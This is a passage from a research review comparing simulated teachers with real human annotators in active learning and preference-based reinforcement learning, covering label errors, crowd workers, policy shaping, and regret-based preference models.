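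One reason may be that random errors in the predictions partly cancel out over hundreds of sentences. CAUSE was hurt by consistently picking sentences with about three times as many entities as usual, which even a rough model can detect. Stray clicks and distractions make individual times unpredictable, but they slow down random sampling too, so they don't necessarily change which method is faster.

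The cancelling is incomplete, however, because a cost-aware learner favors sentences that the model predicts will be quick to label, and some of those predictions are too low. If the model predicts that two equally informative sentences will take 10 and 15 seconds, and both really take 15, the learner will choose the one predicted to take 10 and save no time. The more sentences it can choose from, the more of these underestimated ones it will select.

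A second possible reason is that Wei and colleagues started from a better selection rule. When Chen and colleagues counted words, CAUSE beat random sampling and plain uncertainty sampling did worse than random. Settles, Craven and Friedland applied their predictions of annotation time to plain uncertainty sampling. Correcting for time may only be enough to preserve an advantage that the selection rule already has.

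Correlations are also a poor guide to how well a learner will do. A model can achieve a high correlation just because the data contain both very short and very long items, which are easy to tell apart. Arora, Nyberg and Rosé, who studied in 2009 how long people took to label film reviews, recommend also reporting the typical size of the errors in seconds. Some errors matter more than others for selection. If a model predicts exactly twice the true time for every sentence, the correlation is perfect and dividing by the predictions still gives the correct ranking. If it adds ten seconds to every sentence, the correlation is still perfect, but the predictions overstate the time for short sentences by a larger proportion, so the ranking can change.

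The right ranking may also differ between annotators. Arora and colleagues found that good estimates of annotation time needed information about the annotator and the task as well as the text, and Ringger's model gave separate estimates for annotators of different skill. In Baldridge and Palmer's study, ordinary uncertainty sampling worked best for the expert but did worse than random sampling with suggestions for the beginner. A model fitted to experienced annotators could select queries that take a beginner much longer than it predicts.

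A project can adjust for this by timing its own annotators as they work. The predictions become useful only after some labelling, and the early times may be unrepresentative if people speed up later. This initial labelling would take up a small part of a project lasting months, but the nurses in Chen and colleagues' study worked with each method for only two hours.

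## Whether annotators' errors and refusals resemble simulated ones

In the clinical studies, annotators' accuracy and speed both affected the results. How much accuracy matters depends partly on which items they get wrong.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 sentences, of which 200 are ambiguous and 800 are clear. Two annotators would each mislabel 100 of them, so both have an error rate of 10%. The first errs evenly, on 20 ambiguous sentences and 80 clear ones. The second gets 80 ambiguous sentences wrong and only 20 clear ones. Each of them now labels 200 sentences for random sampling and 200 for a method that queries only ambiguous sentences:

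| Annotator | Wrong labels, random sampling | Wrong labels, ambiguous queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Errs evenly | 20 | 20 |
| Errs mostly on ambiguous sentences | 20 | 80 |

The random sample contains about 40 ambiguous sentences and 160 clear ones. The second annotator mislabels about 16 of the ambiguous sentences and 4 of the clear ones, the same total as the first annotator. A simulated teacher with a 10% error rate, like B-Pref's mistaken teacher, would therefore make as many errors as the second annotator with random sampling, but 60 too few with the other method.

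Real methods usually query a mixture. If a share q of the queries is ambiguous, and the annotator's error rates are e_a on ambiguous sentences and e_c on clear ones, then

share of wrong labels = q × e_a + (1 − q) × e_c

For the second annotator, e_a is 40% and e_c is 2.5%, so about 21% of the labels would be wrong for a method that splits its queries equally.

### When mistakes favour one answer

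It also matters which wrong answer people give. A learner can average out haphazard mistakes, because most labels on similar sentences are usually still correct. But if an annotator always confuses one kind of sentence with another, the learner picks up the same confusion no matter how many labels it gets.

Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2011), in *Evaluating the Impact of Coder Errors on Active Learning*, simulated random and biased errors in the labels of 2,500 sentences containing the German verb *drohen* ("threaten"), which has three senses. The original labels were nearly free of errors, since two people had agreed on 99 of 100 such sentences. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer added random errors by swapping labels while keeping the overall mix of senses about the same, and biased errors by relabelling sentences from a rarer sense as the most common one.

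The table shows accuracy after 500 queries. Active learning used margin sampling.

| Error setting | Random sampling | Active learning, random errors | Active learning, biased errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.763 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| 12% | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.753 |
| 16% | 0.726 | 0.758 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.708 | 0.755 | 0.684 |
| 30% | 0.678 | 0.708 | 0.624 |

Active learning kept its lead of about three percentage points over random sampling even at the 30% setting when errors were random, but fell behind somewhere between 12% and 16% when they were biased. A developer who simulated only random errors would have concluded that the method was robust.

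The harm doesn't seem to come from the learner picking mislabelled sentences more often than chance. In one run with biased errors, 173 of the roughly 2,000 labels in the pool were wrong (8.6%), compared with 93 of the 1,200 the learner picked (7.8%). But the learner picked more than half the pool in that run, which left little room for the error rate among its picks to differ from the pool's.

Rehbein and Ruppenhofer report only one set of results for random sampling at each setting and don't say which kind of error they used, so biased errors might have hurt random sampling just as much.

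They also tried to filter out bad labels. Five classifiers checked each new label, and the system discarded it if all five agreed on a different label or if they were too unsure. In the run above, this removed 116 labels, of which 41 were wrong. At the 16% setting, filtering raised accuracy with biased errors from 0.706 to 0.739, enough to beat random sampling, but at 24% filtering was not enough to beat it.

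Researchers dispute how often real annotators are biased in this way. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer describe a model by Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman in which people answer hard cases as if by tossing a coin. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer disagree with it because, in their experience, an individual annotator's choices on such cases are systematic.

### Six annotators and eight nouns

Their experience came partly from an earlier experiment with real annotators. In *Bringing Active Learning to Life*, Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Palmer (2010) asked six trained annotators to mark the senses of eight German nouns. For each noun, every annotator labelled 150 random sentences and 150 chosen by active learning, in alternating blocks of 50, without knowing which were which. The researchers tested the resulting classifiers on 100 sentences per noun whose labels two annotators had checked.

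The table gives average accuracy after 150 labels. Agreement is corrected for chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce.

| Noun | Agreement between annotators | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ausgang* (outcome) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| *Motiv* (motive) | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| *Quelle* (source) | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| *Anlass* (occasion) | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
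| *Ergebnis* (result) | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| *Resultat* (result) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| *Konsequenz* (consequence) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| *Grund* (reason) | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Rehbein and colleagues report that active learning did best on *Konsequenz* and the three nouns with the highest annotator agreement. They expected it to save no time, since the sentences it chose took longer to label for five of the eight nouns. They ran no simulation on the same nouns, so the experiment can't show how much of a simulated gain remains with real annotators.

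For *Resultat*, the experiment partly fills the gap in the later simulation. With two annotators' labels, active learning produced classifiers that did worse than always guessing the word's most frequent sense. When the same two people labelled random sentences, their classifiers improved much like those of the other four annotators. Their mistakes, whatever they were, therefore hurt active learning more than random sampling.

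An annotator's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how useful their labels were. For *Konsequenz*, active learning worked best with an annotator who was right on 76% of the random sentences, while the least useful labels came from one who was right on 80%. The researchers gave the sentences that the learner had chosen for the 76% annotator to the other five, without the original labels. Labels from three of them produced classifiers that were about as good or better. With labels from the other two, accuracy stayed far below that of always guessing the most common sense. Since the sentences were the same, the difference must lie in the labels. Two of the six annotators had tended to choose a different sense from the most common one in the test sentences, the kind of bias that the later study simulated.

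Learners sometimes pick examples that people find easy, as happened with the word *Ergebnis*. The classifier was poor at identifying one sense, a company's operating result, and kept selecting sentences that used it. Two-thirds of the labels on selected sentences were for this sense, compared with a quarter on random ones. People recognised it easily and labelled the selected sentences faster, in an average of 6.2 seconds instead of 8.1. Active learning still did worse than random selection, probably because its training data had become so unbalanced.

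### Crowd workers who could decline

Trained annotators are a small part of the labelling workforce. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork. Each worker labelled 3,000 texts from one data set and could enter 0 if unsure.

| Data set | Workers | Average accuracy | Declined to label |
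|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 10 | 74% | 3% |
| Consumer complaints, 6 products | 10 | 79% | 8% |
| Film plots, 4 genres | 9 | 57% | 3% |

The workers gave wrong labels much more often than they declined to answer. The simulated annotator in *Anytime Active Learning* often answered "I don't know" but never gave a wrong label. A refusal wastes a query but adds no error to the training data, so a simulator that turns most human mistakes into refusals will make a method look better than it should. Refusal rates also varied widely among workers, with a standard deviation about as large as the average on every data set, so a simulator with one fixed rate would match few workers well.

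Every worker labelled all the texts, so the researchers could replay the answers for any method without collecting the separate human labels each method usually needs. The instructions for the complaints data promised $120 per worker, at which rate 29 workers would cost about $3,500. But the workers labelled the texts in a fixed order, so the replay can't show how people would react to a long run of difficult queries.

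Totakura and colleagues tested eight methods, including random sampling. They started with 500 correctly labelled texts and ran ten rounds, each with a budget of 100 units. A label cost between 1 and 10 units, and more accurate workers charged more. The table shows which methods beat random sampling by a statistically significant margin.

| Method | How it chooses | News | Complaints | Film plots |
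|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Most uncertain texts | No | No | No |
| Coreset | Texts that represent the whole pool | No | Yes | No |
| BADGE | Uncertain and varied texts | No | Yes | No |
| CEAL | A text and the best worker for it | No | Borderline | No |
| ImpOr | A text and the best worker for it | No | Yes | No |
| ActiveLab | New texts, or labelled ones to check again | No | Yes | No |
| Incremental | Several workers for each text | No | Yes | Yes |

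Totakura and colleagues write that every method significantly beat random sampling on the complaints data, but their own test for entropy gives a p-value of 0.47. On the news data, ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr did beat random sampling significantly when the researchers changed the budget to 50, 200 or 300 units. These results all come from three runs per method, so small differences are unreliable.

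The news data also left little room for improvement. The classifier was already about 88% accurate after training on the 500 correct labels, while the workers meant to teach it averaged 74%. When ActiveLab started from only 50 or 100 correct labels, its accuracy rose as it collected more labels.

On film plots, Incremental beat random sampling with far fewer correct labels but a much smaller share of wrong ones, which shows how much label accuracy can matter. It used its budget on about four texts per round, and three of them were labelled correctly. Random sampling covered about 20 texts per round, and 11 were labelled correctly.

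### How the workers' mistakes were distributed

The same experiment shows how strongly real mistakes gather on the items that a learner chooses. For both random sampling and entropy, a randomly chosen worker supplied each label. The share of queries that didn't yield a correct label was:

| Method | News | Complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 29% | 28% | 43% |
| Entropy | 34% | 33% | 50% |

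People did worse on the uncertain texts in all three data sets, as critics of perfect simulated teachers predict. But the failure rate rose by only about a sixth, whereas it quadrupled in the example at the start of this section. Coreset and BADGE, which don't select texts by uncertainty alone, had failure rates close to random sampling's.

The mistakes differed more sharply from simulated ones in that workers tended to get the same articles wrong. All ten workers failed to give the stored label for 89 of the 3,000 news articles, and asking more people can't fix those labels. If each worker had independently gotten a quarter of the articles wrong, the chance of all ten missing a given article would be about one in a million, so there would almost certainly be no such articles among the 3,000.

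Some of the workers' apparent errors may not be mistakes. One article reports that currency traders had become more pessimistic about the dollar. Its stored label is "World", but nine of the ten workers chose "Business", and many readers would agree with them.

Totakura and colleagues also repeated the news experiment with a common kind of error-prone simulated teacher. They trained ten different classifiers on the 500 starting texts and had them answer the queries. The classifiers were 56% to 83% accurate, so their error rates were broadly similar to people's. Yet most methods either did not improve or got worse as they collected these labels. ActiveLab never exceeded 88.3% with the simulated annotators but passed 89% with people.

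In this test, simulating mistakes made active learning look worse than it was with people, probably because the classifiers had learned from the same 500 texts as the learner. They would tend to be wrong where the learner was already wrong, while a person who misreads some articles still knows things the learner doesn't. The researchers didn't run the methods with the stored correct labels, so they couldn't calculate retained gain. Someone else could, because the workers' answers are published.

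### Adaptive queries with live workers

Other researchers have let the learner choose its queries while workers were online. In *Active Learning with Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Laws, Scheible and Schütze (2011) combined active learning with Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In *Effective Active Learning for Complex Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Laws (2013) judges the combination a success. The workers make more mistakes than trained annotators, and Laws proposes ways to limit the damage.

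In *NEXT*, Jamieson, Jain and colleagues built a system for running such experiments and reported one success and one failure. The success was a search for the funniest of 25 captions for a *New Yorker* cartoon. They paid 1,250 people to make 25 comparisons each. For each comparison, one of five algorithms, picked at random, chose the two captions.

Two adaptive algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, soon concentrated on captions that were doing well. Judging from the reported margins of error, Thompson sampling used about 1,500 comparisons to score one of the leading captions, while random sampling used about 260. The margins for the top captions were roughly half as wide as with the other algorithms. Since halving a margin of error takes four times as much data, Jamieson and colleagues conclude that the two algorithms could give confident answers with a quarter of the comparisons. They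 didn't directly measure how soon each algorithm found the right caption. In a separate vote, 1,497 people judged eight leading captions. Thompson sampling had ranked the winner first, UCB second and random sampling third, but the scores were too close for this to mean much.

The failure occurred in a similarity task, where workers saw three computer-generated shapes and said which of two was more like the third. A program used their answers to place all the shapes on a map, with similar ones close together. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) had proposed choosing these questions adaptively. Jamieson and colleagues tested a version of that method, two other adaptive methods and random selection. About 400 people each answered 50 questions.

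No adaptive method predicted people's other answers better than random selection did, though uncertainty sampling may have been slightly better at finding each shape's nearest neighbours. But when the researchers simulated the answers, with random errors and a similar load on the system, uncertainty sampling did measurably better than every other method.

This experiment is one of the few with all four sets of runs needed to calculate a retained gain, and the retained gain for predicting answers was about zero. The simulated gain failed to hold up even though the simulated teacher made mistakes. Jamieson and colleagues suspect that the adaptive methods can't cope with human answers, but they don't rule out a fault in their implementation. They ran the experiment twice and reached the same conclusion both times.

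A learner can average out disagreement more easily in the caption task than in the similarity task. The caption algorithms showed the same few captions to hundreds of people. The similarity task had 12,180 possible questions and about 4,000 answers per method, so a learner could rarely ask the same question many times. If people's answers in the similarity task depart from the simulation's assumptions, the learner is unlikely to detect this.

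### A project whose rules changed

Labels sometimes become wrong because a project later changes its rules. Kagy, Kayadelen and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* that this distorted Baldridge and Palmer's study of Uspanteko. The expert scored lower than the beginner on labelling accuracy only because the expert was following revised rules.

Kagy and colleagues met the same problem at Google while training a program to split Thai text into words, which Thai writing doesn't separate with spaces. They planned to have people label 30,000 sentences, half drawn at random and half chosen by margin sampling with a length penalty, in parallel batches of 1,000. After eight rounds, the project replaced its simple segmentation model with a neural network. At the same time, a revision changed at least one label in 40% of the sentences already annotated.

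Before the switch, active learning gave the simple model a better F1 score than random sampling did, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the neural network on the same sentences. After the switch, the neural network chose the sentences, and active learning needed 33% fewer of them than random sampling to reach random sampling's best score and 43% fewer to reach its final score.

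These savings come from real annotators, with random sampling run alongside, so they are good evidence for the second level of holding up. There was no simulation of the same project to compare them with. The change halfway through is also hard to interpret, because the starting data and test set grew while the model and labels changed. Kagy and colleagues suspect that sentences informative for one model may be less so for another. They found support in a simulation on a different data set, where choosing examples with one type of model and training another could do worse than random sampling.

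The revision also showed how labels influence later queries. The sentences came from two sources, and in one early batch the learner had chosen three times as many from the first source as from the second. With the revised labels, it would have chosen half as many from the first as from the second. A simulation with stored labels misses this effect because it uses the final labels from the start.

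Chance had a large effect too. When Kagy and colleagues trained the neural network ten times on the same data, the share of sentences it would pick from the second source ranged from 50% to 77%. They used the best of ten networks in each round to reduce this variation. Each batch still affects which sentences the learner picks next, so a second live run could have produced a noticeably different saving.

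## Whether people judge by the same standard as the benchmark's reward

Whether an answer is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. When the Google project revised its rules for splitting Thai text, for example, some labels became wrong although no annotator had made a mistake. On a benchmark, the standard is the reward function, so people can disagree with an oracle for two reasons. They may want what the reward function rewards but misjudge the clips, or they may judge the clips well by something the reward function leaves out.

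Mistakes usually make feedback less useful, but judging by a different standard from the benchmark's can make it more useful. In Christiano and colleagues' Ant task, for example, contractors who favoured an upright robot taught it better than the oracle did. People also beat an oracle in tests of policy shaping, where the researchers could investigate why.

### How policy shaping works

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) studied agents that learn a game while a teacher comments "right" or "wrong" on their actions. Earlier methods usually turned each comment into a bonus or a penalty. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each comment as evidence about whether the action is good in that situation.

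Let C be the probability that a comment is correct, and d the number of approvals an action has received in a given situation minus the number of disapprovals. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad before anyone commented, then

Pr(good) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.7 and two more approvals than disapprovals (d = 2), this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. With two more disapprovals than approvals, it is 0.16. If the numbers are equal, it is 0.5.

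The agent also learns from the game's points through Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each action's probability under Q-learning by its probability based on the teacher's feedback, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the agent would go left 60% of the time and right 40% using Q-learning alone, and the teacher has disapproved of left twice and approved of right twice. The products are 0.09 and 0.34, so the agent now goes right 78% of the time.

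Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with simulated teachers, in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher commented on every action and was always right, Advise beat three other methods in both games. When it commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still came first in Frogger but did worse than two of the other methods in Pac-Man.

They also assumed that the teacher knows only one best action for each situation. Where a game offered several equally good actions, they took 10 points off all but one, so that the oracle's choice was the single best.

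### People against an oracle in Pac-Man

Two years later, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 volunteers from their campus. The volunteers watched recorded games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. An oracle judged the same actions. It had learned one strategy that always won, and it marked actions that matched this strategy as correct and all others as bad. It gave no feedback in situations it had not met while learning.

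The researchers gave each set of comments to new agents that played 1,000 games, always with C set to 0.7. The agents eventually mastered these boards with or without help, so the average score over the 1,000 games mainly measures how fast they learned.

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
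| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The oracle's comments added 18 points on each board, and people's comments added 36 and 59. The baseline has no teacher, so its score is the same in both comparisons, and the retained gains are 2.0 and 3.3. People led the oracle by 18 and 41 points, and chance differences between volunteers are unlikely to explain this, because the margins of error are at most about 6 and 23 points even if each person counts as a single observation. But there was only one oracle, and another that had learned a different winning strategy might have taught better or worse.

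Cederborg and colleagues found that some of the oracle's comments were clearly bad. The oracle followed one winning strategy, so it rejected other actions that would also have won the game. Its comments were sound where only one action would escape the ghost. The researchers suggest that people could recognise many ways of winning.

In this case the oracle, not the people, departed from the benchmark's standard. The game gives 500 points for any win and subtracts only one point per step. Griffith and colleagues' simulated tests could not have revealed the problem, because the tests' 10-point deductions left only one best action in each situation.

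An oracle that approved of every winning strategy might have matched or beaten the volunteers. The oracle they were compared with may also have commented less often than they did, which would explain some of their advantage. Cederborg and colleagues didn't test Advise's rivals with people, so we don't know whether its simulated lead over them would hold up.

### What silence means

The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. After the first round, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged the same videos, mirrored so that the volunteers wouldn't recognise them.

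The first instruction removed nearly all of people's advantage over the oracle, while the second changed little. This may be because the first instruction was worded closely to the oracle's own narrow rule. People in the first group were told to approve only when they were sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, and to disapprove whenever it could have done better.

Agents also learned faster when they counted the teacher's silence as approval, even if the teacher had been told that it meant "bad". However, the researchers had played the recorded games themselves, and most of the moves were reasonable. Approving of every recorded move worked better than disapproving of every one, so counting silence as approval might work less well for an agent that still plays badly.

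### When approving of everything slows learning

Cederborg and colleagues' explanation seems to imply that a good teacher approves of every good strategy. Two follow-ups from 2016 found that this depends on the task. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues built several oracles for a grid with two equally short paths to a goal, one of them lined with pits, and ran each oracle 1,000 times.

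Agents learned fastest from an oracle that approved only of the safe path. More surprisingly, an oracle that approved only of the risky path also taught faster than one that approved of both. Its agents' average reward was indistinguishable from the best possible after 109 games, compared with 177 for agents taught by the oracle that approved of both. Sahni and colleagues think that steering the agent down one path helps because it leaves less to explore.

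The result reversed on a larger grid where the agent started each game in a random place. The agent then had to learn what to do everywhere on the grid, and approving of every good path worked best. Broad approval may have helped in Pac-Man because the ghost moves at random, which also puts the agent in varied situations.

For *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, the same group asked ten graduate students to comment on an agent in the smaller grid with pits. Six preferred the safe path, and four had no preference. The game's reward makes the two paths equally good, so the six were applying their own standard, which was safety while the agent is still learning. According to the simulations, feedback based on that standard should be more useful than an impartial oracle's, but the researchers didn't train agents on the students' comments.

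### A hand-written reward for drone acrobatics

Everyone agrees that the aim in Pac-Man is to win, but for many robotics tasks the reward function is only an engineer's attempt to describe what people want. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a small drone to fly powerloops (continuous vertical loops). Their hand-written reward gave points for speed around a circle and deducted points for drifting out of the circle's plane and for jerky commands.

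The researchers first used a simulated teacher that applied this reward. With 1,000 of the teacher's answers, their method, REC, scored 382, compared with 239 for PrefPPO, the method it extends, and 432 for an agent trained directly on the reward. Each score is an average of only three runs, which varied so much that the researchers could not establish statistical significance for all their comparisons.

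One person then gave REC 1,000 answers in place of the simulated teacher. Leaving out ties, the person and the hand-written reward agreed on 60.7% of comparisons. The drone still learned the powerloop well enough to fly it in the real world. It also learned a vertical figure-eight, which had no hand-written reward. Since nobody taught PrefPPO with human answers, the experiment can't show whether REC's lead over PrefPPO holds up with real people.

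Merk and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that it is hard to write down what people want. Human error could also explain some of the disagreement, since guessing would produce 50% agreement. The clips lasted 1.25 seconds, and the researchers acknowledge that a manoeuvre can look better or worse depending on the camera angle. The system also chose some pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and these may have been hard to judge.

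Asking people the same questions twice would help separate the explanations. If every disagreement with the reward were a random slip, a person would give the same answer both times in only 52% of cases (0.607² + 0.393²). Someone with a firm standard of their own would nearly always repeat their answer. The test isn't conclusive, because a person misled by a camera angle would also repeat their answer.

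People might also answer inconsistently because they have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common when people answer complex questions about values, and that researchers should check for it before modelling individual annotators' preferences. It may be less common when people judge drone flights, but someone who has never thought about what makes a good powerloop could easily form an opinion while labelling.

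In Cheng and colleagues' study, the students who judged backflips disagreed with a hand-written reward at almost the same rate, and the robot also learned. The two cases suggest that people's disagreements with a reward function are more systematic than random mistakes.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Five volunteers compared clips while the interface displayed each clip's total reward. In some kinds of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total even though they could see the scores, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

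### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

People who share the benchmark's goal can still disagree with its oracle, because it counts only the rewards inside a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge how good the agent's decisions were, as measured by regret, the amount of future reward those decisions gave up.

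Let V*(s) be the most reward that an agent could still collect from situation s if it acted perfectly from then on. When actions have predictable effects,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, regret with a minus sign then takes the place of summed reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(−regret(A)) / [exp(−regret(A)) + exp(−regret(B))]

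Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V*(start) is −5. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, ending three steps from it, and in clip B it takes two steps away, ending seven steps from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so an oracle that adds up rewards rates them equally. But the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for A and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for B, and the formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers A.

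People sometimes prefer a different clip from the one the benchmark's reward scores higher. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The second car has lost points for the scrape, so an oracle picks the first, though most people would probably prefer the second.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught crowd workers the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted these with the cross-entropy loss, for which lower is better:

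| Model of preference | Loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column shows each loss as a probability. The regret model predicted people's answers better, but neither model came close to predicting them all. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because people sometimes called two clips equal.

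A second test supports the idea that people judge a clip by more than the rewards in it. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the agent's prospects improved more.

The model of preference also affected feedback efficiency. Knox and colleagues split the human answers into training sets and learned a reward function from each set under both models. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-perfect driving. The researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without them it did worse than an agent that moved at random.

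Benchmarks can hide one weakness of summed reward. If a learner raises its estimate of every step's reward from −1 to +1, the difference between two clips of equal length stays the same, so the estimate fits people's answers just as well. But the agent now earns more reward by never reaching the goal. This can't happen if every run lasts the same number of steps, and Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often fix the length of runs partly for this reason.

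### How stable the standard is

Judging by regret requires people to recognise the best decision, which may be unrealistic for a difficult task. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people also consider what the agent can do. A short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to make mistakes may prefer a longer road. In their human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people use the behaviour they have seen to predict what will happen after a clip, without knowing the best possible behaviour.

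The way researchers ask people for preferences also affects which standard they use. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery game and showed some people each clip's summed reward and others its regret. Both groups' answers shifted towards the measure they were shown, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to apply one of the two standards also worked. When the trained people moved to a different game, only the training in summed reward still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

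Researchers can therefore make a simulated teacher more realistic without changing its program, by training people to answer as it does. But this doesn't necessarily improve learning. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to use the summed-reward rule, people followed it more closely, but a learner that assumed this rule did comparatively poorly with their answers. Results were better when people were trained to use regret and the learner assumed regret.

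### Scoring an agent that people taught

If people judge by a different standard from the benchmark's reward, researchers have to decide which standard to use when they score the trained agent. Christiano and colleagues note that they can score an agent exactly only if they know the reward function behind the teacher's preferences. Otherwise they can only watch the agent and judge whether it does what the person wanted. Lee and colleagues say they built B-Pref around simulated teachers partly because researchers don't have access to people's reward functions.

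Tests with people on benchmark tasks tend to score results with the benchmark's reward, which can understate success. Suppose the reward for a walking robot counts only speed. With an oracle as the teacher, a new method reaches a normalised return of 0.90 and its baseline reaches 0.80. Human teachers also want the robot to walk smoothly. The new method learns this from their answers and slows the robot down, so its return falls to 0.70. The baseline learns little more than that the robot should move forward, so its robot walks jerkily but earns a return of 0.75. The retained gain is −0.05 / 0.10, or −0.5, even though the teachers would choose the new method's robot.

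When people judge by a different standard than the benchmark's reward, the difference distorts comparisons between methods, because a method that follows people's answers more closely moves further from the benchmark's standard. A method that partly ignores its teachers can therefore look robust.

Results with real people are often ambiguous. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared scripted labels with human ones, including some that other researchers had collected for *Preference Transformer*. On one data set for a two-legged walker, the agent scored 108.1 with scripted labels and 90.8 with human ones. On a similar data set for the one-legged Hopper, it scored 105.7 with scripted labels and 109.3 with human ones. The walker's lower score with human labels could mean that people mislabelled clips or that they preferred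 another way of walking.

An agent with a low score can also be a failure by people's standards. For example, the passive agent that Ibarz and colleagues got in Montezuma's Revenge was probably not what their annotators wanted. Researchers who blame a low score on a difference in standards therefore need separate evidence that people like the result.

Researchers could score both agents by a human standard by showing their final behaviour to people who don't know which method produced which, though these judges may not share the original teacher's taste. Merk and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they let their annotator choose which version of the trained drone policy to fly, instead of taking the one with the highest reward.

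Researchers can also teach people the benchmark's reward before they answer, as Knox and colleagues did. The benchmark's score is then a fair measure, but the experiment shows only how well people can pass on a goal that someone else gave them.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes both standards part of the agent's goal. At each step, the agent receives

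reward = task reward + λ × predicted human reward

where λ sets how much people's preferences count. With a large λ, the agent may give up some performance for the sake of safety if that is what people prefer. The task reward alone can't show whether such an agent has succeeded, so researchers would have to report both parts.

Researchers could also check how well a reward function matches people's preferences before they use it as a benchmark. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure that compares a person's ranking of different sets of behaviour with the reward function's ranking. On tasks where the two match closely, a lower score with human teachers would be more likely to reflect mistakes. However, the measure depends on people's stated preferences, and the paper warns that it can mislead if these don't reflect what people believe.

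## Whether the better method in simulation is still better with people

A developer choosing between two methods needs to know which one learns better from people, and by how much. Testing both with people is expensive when each method picks its own queries.

Comparing methods on real people's answers takes less labelling in offline reinforcement learning. The agent learns from a recording of earlier behaviour and never acts during training, so researchers can draw pairs of segments from the recording at random, ask people to compare them once, and train every method on the same answers. This design suits methods that try to learn more from the answers they get, but it can't test methods for choosing better pairs to ask about, such as the active queries that lost their advantage over random ones in Zhou and Biyik's experiment. Studies with this design also usually compare scores at a fixed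 number of labels, which shows how far one method leads another but not how many labels it saves.

### A reward model that gives some moments more weight

*Preference Transformer* (2023) used this design to test a new kind of reward model. The standard model predicts a reward for each step from the current situation and action alone, then adds up the rewards with equal weight. The researchers doubted both assumptions because a step's value may depend on what came before it, and people may judge a clip mainly by a few striking moments.

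Their model gives each segment a weighted total,

W = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

and uses W in place of the summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each reward r_t depends on everything in the segment up to step t. Each weight w_t depends on the whole segment, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a walking robot in clip A earns a reward of 2 at each of three steps and then falls, for a reward of −3. In clip B it shuffles along, earning 0.5 at each of four steps. With equal weights, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A. If the model has learned to put 70% of the weight on the fall and 10% on each of the other steps, A scores −1.5 and B still scores 0.5, so the model predicts that a person will prefer B.

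The network learns the rewards and the weights together from people's answers. The weights serve only to identify which steps the answers were about, and the agent then trains on the rewards alone. When a four-legged robot had to cross a maze, the weights rose sharply as it turned towards the goal or flipped over.

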